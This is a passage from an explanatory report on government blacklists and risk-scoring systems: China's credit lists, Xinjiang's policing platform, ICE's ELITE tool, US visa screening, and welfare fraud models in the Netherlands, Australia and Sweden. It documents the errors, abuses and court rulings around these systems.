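The rate at which courts list the wrong person is unknown because the published totals do not separate debtors who paid from people who should never have been listed. Some complaints are documented, though. Human Rights Watch described in 2017 how Li Xiaolin, a lawyer, could not buy a plane ticket home from a work trip and then discovered that a court had listed him because it considered his written apology "insincere". Li believed he had settled the matter long before.

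China's Supreme People's Court said in March 2026 that overworked courts sometimes broke the rules on enforcement, and that the problem was fairly serious in some places, according to the state television report. The court has started a three-year campaign to fix 27 steps in the enforcement process, from searching for property to handling the money. It did not say how many of the violations involved wrongful blacklisting.

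### Credit repair on the other lists

Other agencies' lists follow different rules, which have changed a great deal in 2026. The national planning agency's Credit Repair Measures, in force since April 1, set out how to end the publication of a bad record and the penalties that go with it. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains how they sort records into three levels:

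| Level | Typical cause | How long the record is public |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A warning or small fine | Up to 3 months, or not at all |
| General | A large fine or confiscation of illegal gains | 3 months to 1 year |
| Serious | A blacklisting, an order to close, or repeated violations | 1 to 3 years |

A firm can apply for repair after the minimum period. It must have corrected what it did wrong, met all its obligations and publicly promised that its documents are genuine. It applies through the government website Credit China, which should reply within 10 working days, or 20 in a complicated case. When the maximum period ends, the record should come down automatically. A firm that submits false documents gets a new public record for three years, during which it cannot repair the old one.

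It is unclear how much of a firm's old record officials can still see after credit repair. CMS says that credit platforms must stop using and sharing a record once a firm has had it removed. But *信用修复没有方便之门* ("There is no easy door to credit repair"), an October 2026 commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, says that real repair never deletes historical facts and only changes a record's status from "unrepaired" to "repaired".

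Some newer rules let people object before anything is published. Since October 1, China's financial regulator has been able to blacklist those who obtain loans by fraud or get licences through bribery, among others. According to Economic Information Daily, the regulator must first notify the person or firm and let them argue their case. This order is better than the court list's, where people make a formal request for correction after they are listed. Those on the regulator's list can apply for early removal after a year.

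The market regulator's new measures, in force since July 15, focus on who decides whether to blacklist a firm. According to Lexis China's *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities* (2026), the officials who investigate and punish a firm must pass the case to the credit supervision department, which lists the firm. Firms can now also be listed for serious fraud or concealment in the information they publish about themselves.

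Repair is getting harder for some firms. The National Bureau of Statistics blacklists firms for serious breaches of the rules on statistics, and its 2022 rules let them apply for repair after six months. In October 2026 it announced a revision, effective December 1, that makes firms wait a year and lets their records stay public for up to three years instead of one. But the revised rules also end the publication of managers' personal details, Securities Times reported.

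### Who uses repair

Use of credit repair, the process for removal, varies widely from list to list. State television reported in August 2026 that 285,000 businesses in Beijing had completed credit repair with the market regulator in the first half of the year. That total includes routine cases. A shop that forgets to file its annual report, for example, goes on a register of "abnormal" businesses, and the system removes it automatically when it files. Businesses on the regulator's actual blacklist apply for removal, and officials in Beijing now have seven working days to decide.

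The tax blacklist is a better guide to what happens after serious offences. The tax authorities took 12,028 names off it in the first nine months of 2026, but only 1,219, about one in ten, had earned early removal by paying what they owed, according to *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用* (刘, 2026). Those 1,219 paid 1.355 billion yuan in total, an average of about 1.1 million yuan (around $150,000) each, and 511 of them had applied through Credit China. Early removals rose 30.93% from a year earlier. Tax offices now send instructions for early removal with the notice of listing, which may explain some of the increase.

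The repair procedure has also attracted swindlers. It is free, but Economic Daily describes middlemen who charge high fees, forge official documents and promise to clean records that don't qualify. Many of them exploited a one-off central bank offer on credit reports, which are separate from the blacklists. The bank agreed to hide overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan each if the borrower repaid them by March 31, 2026. According to the bank's notice, this happened automatically, so borrowers didn't need to pay a middleman to apply.

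### When a flag serves politics

Officials can also use the lists against people who annoy them, because a lookup enforces whatever they enter. The best-known case on the court list is Liu Hu, an investigative journalist from Chongqing. Police detained him in 2013 after he publicly accused a senior official of neglecting his duties, and held him for almost a year. Prosecutors dropped the case. Liu later lost a defamation suit over something else he had posted online, and in 2017 he found he could not book a flight.

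Liu told CBS News in 2018 that the court had ordered him to apologise for his posts and then decided that his apology was insincere. He also said he couldn't buy property or send his child to a private school. Wired magazine reported in late 2017 that a judge had told him he had sent the money he owed to the wrong account, and that he paid again but remained on the list.

These accounts come mainly from Liu. No inquiry has established that the court listed him because of his journalism, and no official is known to have been punished. Formally, he had lost a lawsuit and had not satisfied the court. But nobody can check whether someone is "sincere" the way they can check a bank transfer, and that standard allowed a judge to keep a critic of officials off planes without accusing him of a political offence. This took only a defamation ruling and an ordinary blacklist, not a score or a secret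 algorithm.

The evidence of abuse is much stronger in Henan province. In April 2022, several small rural banks there stopped letting customers withdraw their savings online. Depositors from around the country travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. China was still using *health codes*, phone apps that showed green, yellow or red according to a person's supposed risk of carrying Covid-19. People had to scan a code to enter most public places, and a red result could mean quarantine. In June, depositors who were neither ill nor known to have been exposed scanned a code in Zhengzhou and found that their health codes had turned red.

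On June 22, Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a code after arriving in the city. The other 871 were outside Zhengzhou and had scanned pictures of its codes that other people sent them. No health risk could explain that pattern, which suggests that the system was checking people who scanned the codes against a list of the banks' customers.

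The authorities blamed five officials. They found that Feng Xianbin, a senior official in the city's political and legal affairs committee, and Zhang Linlin, head of the local Communist Youth League, had decided on the red codes without authorisation. Both held posts in the city's pandemic control headquarters. Feng lost his Party and government positions. Zhang received a serious Party warning and a demotion, and the other three received lighter penalties. In their announcement, the authorities listed no criminal charges and did not say whether anyone above Feng had known.

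## Where does software pick out people for police action?

In Xinjiang, a region in northwest China, software has helped police decide whom to look for, whereas the officials in Zhengzhou already knew whom they wanted to stop. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, and by credible estimates the government has held up to a million of them in "political education" camps since late 2016. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) picked out many of the detainees. The IJOP is closer to the popular fear of AI control than anything in the social credit system.

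### What the Xinjiang platform collected

Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from a phone app that officials use to send it information and receive its instructions. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch published the results in 2019 in *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The researchers had no password and never reached the central system, so they could see the tasks the app gave officials but not how the platform processed the information they sent back.

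Officials typed in much of the data by hand. They recorded people's height, blood type, car, bank account, relatives and religious and political status during home visits, on the street and inside the camps. From 2014, the Xinjiang authorities sent 200,000 officials and state employees to visit and watch households. The app also singled out 36 types of people for special attention.

The platform also drew data from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe an identity card before they could fill up. Some checkpoints also collected identifying codes from the phones of people walking through, who had no way of knowing. The platform linked all this data to people's national ID numbers.

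### From an alert to a camp

The platform alerted officers when it detected something it classed as irregular, such as a phone going silent or someone leaving their home district without permission, staying abroad "too long" or refuelling a car registered to somebody else. Officers also had to investigate people whose relatives had got a new phone number. The app treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many of the virtual private networks (VPNs) that people use to get around censorship.

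When a household used far more electricity than usual, an officer received the meter readings, went to the house and asked why. The app offered a menu of answers, such as new appliances, renovation work or "no explanation", and the officer chose whether to refer the case for a deeper police investigation. The app's code contained three possible orders for a person the system recognised at a checkpoint: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

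People often learned that they were on a list only when an alarm sounded. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in police detention. He could go anywhere for a week after his release, but then set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall. Police told him that the list changed every day and that he should stay away from public places.

Officials assessed the people the platform flagged, using its information and other sources, before deciding whether to send them to a camp. A leaked spreadsheet that Human Rights Watch analysed in December 2020 names more than 2,000 detainees from part of Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, and gives the reason the platform picked out each one. One woman, "Ms. T", was flagged for "links to sensitive countries". The evidence was four phone calls from a foreign number in March 2017, which the platform had timed to the second. The researchers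 rang the number and reached her sister.

Other people on the list had studied the Quran without permission, worn a veil, repeatedly switched off their phones, or been born after 1980 and seemed "untrustworthy". The authorities cited terrorism or extremism, which Chinese law defines very broadly, for only about 10% of the detainees. They accused none of these people of committing or planning violence, and detained about four in five of them because of something a relative had done. This contradicts the government's claim that its systems target criminals "with precision". However, the spreadsheet covers one small area and includes only detainees, so it can't show how many other people officials investigated but did not detain.

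An anonymous source leaked the file, so its authenticity needs checking. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on it. The researchers also compared nearly 200 ID numbers from the file with the courts' public blacklist of people who have not complied with judgments and found two matches, which suggests that the numbers belong to real people.

Officials did not always make careful decisions about the people the platform flagged. One official who worked with the system told Human Rights Watch that early on, police and the village committee would take away anyone he and his colleagues marked as suspicious. Once they had arrest quotas, officers began detaining people for drunkenness, laziness or arguing with neighbours and calling them extremists. But by mid-2019, he and his colleagues were exhausted, and if the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working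 in his fields and close the case when the answer was yes. Officials reviewed the alert each time, but pressure from above seems to have affected the result more than anything the flagged person had done.

### Rules, points and software bugs

Most of the alerts that Human Rights Watch found needed only simple rules, not a learned model. For example, if the driver at a petrol pump was not the car's registered owner, the platform sent an officer an alert to investigate. Some of the cameras feeding the platform used AI to recognise faces. The researchers could not tell whether the platform itself also used learned models, but they suspected it was less sophisticated than the authorities claimed.

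Administrators in Xinjiang also rated people as high, medium or low risk, often on a 100-point scale, according to *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation (Kang, 2025). People lost points for having a beard, for being between 15 and 55, or for being Uyghur. This resembles the imagined national score much more than Rongcheng's points do, because a person could lose their freedom over a bad result. But officials set these deductions themselves, so the discrimination was written into the rules.

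The investigation drew on leaked emails, a leaked copy of the software and interviews with 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers. It traces the program behind the platform to a Shanghai company, Landasoft, which had copied a product owned by IBM. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014. Human Rights Watch names a different supplier, a subsidiary of the state defence contractor CETC. Both accounts could be right, as a system of this size usually has several suppliers.

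In one week of 2017 the platform marked 24,412 people as suspicious, and officials detained most of them. Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug that had wrongly rated hundreds of people high-risk, so that those people could be released. A former officer who checked ID cards found that the cameras often misidentified people. Yet Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government, said that officers heard "computers cannot lie" and often obeyed out of fear.

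The system flagged Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist at a military hospital, in February 2018 because she had visited her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss assumed it was a mistake until he checked and found her name. An officer then made her sign a confession without telling her what she had done wrong. She had no court or office to appeal to. Human Rights Watch found that police and other officials decided on these detentions without prosecutors or judges, although China's constitution requires one or the other to approve every arrest.

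### The platform since 2020

There is little evidence about the platform itself after 2020. By 2018 and 2019, officials were already using its data for other purposes, such as vetting applicants for police jobs and choosing "politically reliable" Uyghurs to send to factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. The contract was worth about 281 million yuan ($43 million), but it is unclear how police there use the system.

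No public account shows whether the Xinjiang platform still works as it did in 2018. Kang reported in September 2025 that vast numbers of people in Xinjiang and Tibet still faced travel restrictions. The Xinjiang government replied that it uses surveillance technology to prevent terrorism and crime and respects residents' legal rights. It also said it does not target any ethnic group, but the point deduction for being Uyghur seems to contradict this.

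### Police lists in the rest of China

Police elsewhere in China buy much of the same equipment. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg, analyses about 76,000 procurement notices that government and Party offices published between 2004 and May 2020. According to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*, the number of notices grew by nearly 1,900% from 2010 to 2019. In 2019, authorities in at least 998 counties, about a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment.

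Many of the notices describe automated watch lists. Police keep lists of *key persons*, which include former prisoners, drug users, people with serious mental illness, persistent petitioners and anyone else officials see as a threat to stability. A camera system compares passing faces with the lists and raises an alarm when it finds a match. One district of Hangzhou bought a system that could hold 999 lists, each with its own threshold, so police could accept more false alarms for one group than for another.

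Some officials wanted to go further and score everyone. Two counties in Gansu province, using identical wording, described a system that would give a daily score to each person its cameras captured. It would consider, for instance, whether someone was new to the area, had appeared in a "high-risk zone" or had entered a place without leaving it. If these counties got what they described, some Chinese police do score whole populations by camera. The notices can't confirm this because they record what officials wanted and sometimes what they paid for, but not what worked.

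The clearest plan for a learned model came from Harbin, in the northeast. In 2017 the police of one district sought a "terrorist and violent person prediction module" that would train on old case files and then classify "all people" by their potential for terrorism. Such a module would run into the base rate problem. In a district of a million people with ten plotters, a model that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would give police about 10,000 suspects, more than 99.9% of them innocent. Real plotters are also too rare to provide many training examples.

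ChinaFile found China's surveillance badly fragmented. More than 8,500 agencies appear as buyers in about 22,000 notices of awarded contracts. No single database holds all the data, and even an advanced tracking system may lose someone who crosses a county line. Facial recognition was less common than foreign coverage implied. When Chongxin county in Gansu sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, it listed only five as suitable for recognising faces. Batke and Ohlberg concluded that coordination was partial at best and that the technology's effectiveness was uncertain.

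Samantha Hoffman, an analyst who spoke to ChinaFile, warned against taking too much comfort from this, because officials were already standardising their systems and did not need perfect ones. Her warning carries more weight now because the data end in mid-2020, and cameras and the models that interpret their footage have improved since then. Xinjiang still stood apart in the notices, mainly because police there watched entire ethnic groups. ChinaFile found nothing like Xinjiang's dense checkpoints elsewhere, and outside the region it found similar small street-corner police stations only in Tibet.

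### The people behind the cameras

Minxin Pei's *The Sentinel State* (2023) describes Chinese surveillance as above all labour-intensive, and he thinks this focus on equipment misses the most important part of the system. In *China Leadership Monitor*, he estimates from local government yearbooks that 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, are ordinary informants, excluding the specialised informants whom the police recruit.

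The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) puts China's uniformed police at about 2 million and its domestic security agents at perhaps 100,000. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed 91,000 full-time officers for a much smaller population. At that ratio, China would need 8.4 million officers. Pei argues there that China manages with far fewer because it concentrates on priority targets and combines technology with informants and other labour. He accepts that technology has made the Party's surveillance much stronger, but says it has many blind spots, and people still have to go and check where a key person is.

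Kang describes the Yang family in Jiangsu province, who have experienced both kinds of surveillance. They have spent 16 years protesting against the seizure of their farmland. More than a dozen cameras surround their house, and the government receives records of their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases and calls. They have tried about 20 times in the past few years to take their complaint to Beijing, and each time masked men have physically stopped them, often before they set out. Police may have learned from the data when the Yangs were about to travel, but stopping them still required people on the ground. Criminal charges sent to the father in 2025 put the cost of stopping the family's petitions at about $37,000.

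Evidence from Xinjiang also largely supports Pei. The region recruited nearly 100,000 officers and built more than 7,000 police outposts to act on its software's output. But Pei's informant figures are rough estimates, and a headcount can't measure how much more each officer achieves with a list of names. Economists have found that local purchases of facial recognition were followed by less unrest, which suggests that the equipment itself has some effect.

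Technology's role in individual cases is hard to isolate. The lawyer Xu Zhiyong hid for nearly two months before police caught him in February 2020. He avoided mobile phones but sometimes went out for meals and exercise. Nobody outside the police knows whether a camera, an informant or ordinary detective work led to his capture.

### A map for American immigration officers

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, has a tool called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), made by the software company Palantir. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed the tool in January 2026 from internal ICE material and an officer's sworn testimony. Later that month, 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* included a version of the manual.

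ICE users see a map with pins for potential deportation targets and can open a dossier on each person. The map has filters such as "Location", "Operations" and "Criminality". Addresses come from several government agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services. The digital rights group EFF points out that this department includes Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and that states have gone to court over the sharing of Medicaid data.

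The software gives each address a "confidence score", which estimates how likely a person is to live there. The score does not rate the person or indicate whether ICE may lawfully arrest them. A naturalised citizen who has lived in one house for 20 years could have a much higher score than a fugitive who moves every month. The published descriptions do not explain how the software calculates the score, so it could use a learned model or a simple set of rules about which records to trust.

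The score helps officers decide where to go. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* quotes testimony from an officer identified as JB, who compared the tool to Google Maps. He said that officers would not go to a house with a single pin and a 10% chance that the person lived there, but would choose a place with more pins. According to the user guide, the tool is for finding "high-value targets", but JB's account suggests that officers also used it to find neighbourhoods where they could make many arrests.

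JB was testifying about an operation in Woodburn, Oregon, on October 30, 2025. Officers went to an apartment complex that one of them called "target rich" in a group chat. They read out number plates at random for a colleague to check against a database. One plate, on a white van, belonged to someone on a target list, so they followed the van without confirming who was driving. They smashed a window and pulled out a farmworker whom court papers call M-J-M-A-. An officer photographed her face with another app, Mobile Fortify, which suggested a possible match. When the officer tried again, the app returned a different person. According to International Business Times UK, agents detained about 35 other people that day.

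Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that the court learned the map showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean only that they had past contact with the immigration authorities. The category could include people who had immigrated legally and become citizens. One agent testified that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". Another said his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

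In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE had probably been arresting people in Oregon unlawfully. Federal law allows an immigration arrest without a warrant only if the officer has reason to believe that the person is in the country illegally and is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. The judge found a pattern of officers making arrests without assessing the risk of escape. The government argued that a new ICE memo, which required officers to assess and record that risk every time, had solved the problem, but the judge doubted that officers were following it.

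He ordered ICE to make that assessment before any warrantless arrest in Oregon and to report on such arrests every 30 days. The government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order covers only Oregon and does not stop ICE from using ELITE.

Much less is known about ImmigrationOS, a broader system that ICE hired Palantir to build in 2025 to help choose deportation targets and track departures. In 2026 Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, sued for the training materials, the contracts and ICE's correspondence with Palantir. Without such documents, it is hard to tell how ImmigrationOS relates to ELITE or whether it ranks people.

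### Screening visa holders for what they say

The US government has also sought out foreign students because of their opinions. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department was launching "Catch and Revoke", a programme that would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials would cancel the visas of students who appeared to support Hamas or other groups the US lists as terrorist organisations.

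The government does not appear to have published the name of the software, its error rate or the number of people who lost visas because of it. In July 2025 a senior Homeland Security official testified in a lawsuit brought by university professors that his analysts had examined more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website where activists profile critics of Israel. AI may have found other people, but the public evidence doesn't show how many.

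The government denies having a policy of deporting people for their views. It argues that a visa is a privilege it can withdraw from people who support terrorism or whose presence harms US foreign policy. In September 2025, Judge William Young in Boston rejected that account and ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian opinions. The ruling concerned the punishment of speech, regardless of how officials found it. In January 2026 he ordered protections for noncitizen members of the academic associations that had sued.

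In another case, in New York, three unions representing car workers, communications workers and teachers are challenging the online monitoring itself, including the use of AI. They argue that the monitoring frightens their members into silence. The case was still open in May 2026, when the unions updated their complaint.

An ordinary database search affected a larger group of students. In spring 2025 officials checked the names of about 1.3 million foreign students against a national crime database and found about 6,400 matches. The government then ended the legal status of many students, including some whose charges a court had dismissed. At a hearing in Washington on April 29, a federal judge said there had been no real process, only an email listing the people and another with the instruction to "get rid of them all". By then many students had sued, and the government had begun restoring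 students' records.

### How the systems compare

| | Xinjiang platform | Watch lists elsewhere in China | ELITE | Visa screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Home visits, phones, cameras, meters, travel | Cameras, police files, travel and hotel records | Addresses and files from government agencies | Social media, activists' profiles |
| Trigger | Mostly simple rules | A match with a list | Many pins in one area | Apparent support for listed groups |
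| Human decision | Officials assess each person, at times under quotas | Police decide whether to act | Officers choose the place and whom to arrest | Officials decide whether to revoke |
| Consequence | Interrogation, travel limits, camps | Monitoring, being stopped or sent home | Arrest, possible deportation | Loss of visa, possible detention |
| Remedy | None that works | No known way to check or contest a listing | Courts, usually after arrest | Courts, with some wins |

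In all four systems a person makes the final decision, but this protects people only if that person is free to disagree with the software. Arrest targets make disagreement less likely. Xinjiang's officials had quotas, and an ICE team in Oregon had a target of eight arrests a day. The two situations differ greatly in scale and cruelty, but in both, officers had a reason to act on weak leads.

The largest difference is what a person can do afterwards. M-J-M-A-'s lawyers filed a petition on the day of her arrest. ICE released her within days, and its officers later had to explain under oath how they chose her apartment complex. Ms. T never got a hearing. Her sister has heard, through an intermediary, that she now works in a factory and is allowed home only at weekends.

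## How have democracies scored people who claim benefits?

Welfare offices in several democracies use software to decide which claimants to investigate. The software usually calculates a risk score, which estimates how likely a claimant is to be receiving money they are not entitled to. Officials have plenty of data for these scores because claimants have to tell the state far more about their lives than most citizens do.

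### From old investigations to a new ranking

To score claimants with machine learning, a benefits office trains a model on its records of past investigations. It labels each person by whether inspectors found a breach of the rules, and adds details such as their age, address and missed appointments. The office then uses the model to score everyone who currently gets benefits, and investigates those with the highest scores.

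The model learns only from people whom somebody chose to investigate, and this can skew its scores even if no inspector was prejudiced. Suppose 10% of women and 10% of men on benefits break a rule. The office investigates 100 women after tip-offs from people who know them, and finds that 40 have broken a rule. It also investigates 100 men only because they live in a certain neighbourhood, and finds that 10 have. In the office's records, women look four times as likely as men to break a rule, so a model trained on those records will move women up the list. The next year, inspectors will investigate more women and so find more cases among them. Retraining the model could correct the mistake, but only if the office keeps checking enough men for a fair comparison.

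For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a cruder tool, a spreadsheet and script known as the *fraudescorekaart* (fraud scorecard), according to *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation. Its risk indicators included driving a taxi, having a certain level of education and living in a poor neighbourhood. A high score often led to extra checks, including unannounced home visits.

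### Rotterdam's model

The best-documented machine-learned score comes from Rotterdam, the second-largest Dutch city, which used it from 2017 to 2021. In March 2023, Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an investigation based on the model and its training data. The reporters had asked governments across Europe for such material, and only Rotterdam handed over its model. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) recounts that the city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the source code of charts it sent to the reporters.

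The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations and scored roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, according to a version of the story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, past relationships and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. According to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, the model contains 500 *decision trees*, each a branching series of up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman. The answers lead to a value at the end of a branch. Each new tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the model combines all 500 values into a score between 0 and 1.

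Officials investigated people from the top 10% of the list, about 1,000 a year on average. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements. Inspectors visited others at home and reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there.

To see how a single characteristic affected scores, the journalists made two copies of the training data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other. They ran both copies through the model and compared the scores, then repeated this for other characteristics and for combinations of them.

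| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| From old to young | Average score rises from 0.45 to 0.559 |
| From man to woman | 1.25 times as likely to be in the top 10% |
| From good to poor Dutch | About 2.2 times as likely |
| From single Dutch man to migrant mother | More than 5 times as likely |

These results show what moved the scores, but not how often the model was wrong about each group. To measure that, the journalists needed to know which people in the data had actually broken a rule, and the city withheld this on privacy grounds. Some groups may break the rules more often than others. But age affected the scores more than anything else, and the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model therefore had very little evidence about the people it scored as most suspicious. It also used language skills, and the Netherlands Institute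 for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin, even if the prediction is accurate.

The archive was also skewed, as in the example above. Many of its investigations began with anonymous tips or with "theme" checks on a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of those the city checked at random.

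According to Rotterdam's internal documents, the model was 50% better than random selection. At that rate, 1,000 random investigations would find about 210 people breaking a rule, and 1,000 guided by the model would find about 315. The other 685 people the model selected would go through an investigation that found no violation. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the city's performance chart, called the model "essentially random guessing". The city's figure suggests it was somewhat better than that.

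Rule-breaking here includes small mistakes as well as deliberate fraud, and some people lost part or all of their benefits over such mistakes. Hundreds of people have had their benefits stopped after a high score led to an investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. The city had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. It also said no such model could be completely free of bias. Amsterdam later spent years trying to build a model free of bias, an effort Lighthouse Reports has also documented.

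### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority also used a learned model, in a scandal that did far more damage. The authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, usually in advance, and parents pay the rest. For years, it read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole allowance if they could not prove they had paid their full share. Suppose a family received €12,000 in a year and should have added €1,500, but had receipts for only €1,000. The authority would demand all €12,000 back over the missing €500. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

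The model selected applications for officials to check. Until 2018, its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found that the model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often and that a self-learning mechanism reinforced the pattern. A civil servant had to review each flagged case but received no explanation for the high score. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

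Many families got into trouble without the model being involved. In 2014, for example, investigators who suspected one childminding agency of fraud stopped the allowances of about 300 of its customers. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which kept them from getting an affordable repayment plan. Braun and colleagues note that it remains unclear how large a role the model played in the scandal.

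The model made some families, especially those without Dutch nationality, more likely to be checked. The harm a check could do depended on the repayment rule and on officials who treated missing paperwork as fraud. A family checked at random would have owed the same €12,000. If the rule had required only the missing €500, a biased model would still have been unjust, but it would have ruined far fewer people.

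Parents fell into debt, some couples divorced, and some families lost custody of their children. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

By the end of 2025, the Dutch state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to Vaste commissie voor Financiën's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of government answers to the parliamentary finance committee. Each parent gets at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The state had paid just over €1.7 billion in this basic compensation. The whole recovery operation, which includes debt relief and other support, had cost about €6.9 billion, and the state has budgeted about €11.3 billion for it in total.

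The number of victims is now in dispute. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had counted parents as victims if the tax authority stopped their allowance without first sending them a letter. NRC's sources say many did get letters and that senior officials ignored internal warnings about this. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report but said it could not tell how many parents it had wrongly compensated without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, the number of real victims is at most about 24,000.

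A quick first check turned away 14,805 parents whom a full assessment later recognised as victims. Judges have set 17,937 deadlines for overdue decisions, and the recovery office missed 14,083 of them. The government aims to make an offer to every victim entitled to extra compensation by the end of 2027. But Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling most of these claims completes about 300 a month and needs to reach at least 675.

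The cost to the state may also grow. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions, cites a ruling published on November 25, 2026, in which a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia did similar damage between 2015 and 2019 with simple arithmetic. Its Robodebt scheme was meant to find people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed annual income. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains.

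A hypothetical café worker earns A$1,900 a fortnight for half the year. Her hours are then cut, and for the other half she earns A$100 a fortnight and claims benefits. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She correctly reports earning A$100 each fortnight while on benefits, but the system uses the average and treats the other A$900 as undeclared income. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100, the system calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. It bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

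Averaging works only for people whose income hardly changes. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford shows that only about 5% of Newstart recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, as did under 3% of those on youth payments. Newstart was the main unemployment payment.

The agency also reversed the burden of proof by asking people to show that they had not under-reported their income, sometimes from many years earlier, and issuing a debt if they couldn't. In one test case, officials had added a 10% penalty and taken money from a woman's tax refund. The government conceded that all of this was unlawful. In an order quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the judge said there was "no probative material" to support the assumption that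 the woman had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Some officials had known about the legal problem from the start. Advice from 2014 warned that averaging might not comply with social security law, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled another department while it was preparing the proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the ombudsman, who then cleared the scheme in 2017. The commission referred neither of them for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

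The scheme raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Some people went without food, and two mothers told the courts about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

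The government has cancelled or refunded the debts, and in 2022 it paid out about A$112 million in a first settlement. On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. According to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people registered for a share, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028.

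### Sweden, France, Denmark and the United Kingdom

Investigations elsewhere in Europe have found similar problems to Rotterdam's. Sweden's social insurance agency scored parents who claimed money for staying at home with a sick child. In 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed about 6,000 claims. Rotterdam had withheld the results of its checks, but the journalists had the Swedish agency's results, so they could count the model's mistakes. The model wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and low earners more often than others. The agency replied that the system complied with Swedish law and that people entitled to the benefit would get it whether or not the model flagged them.

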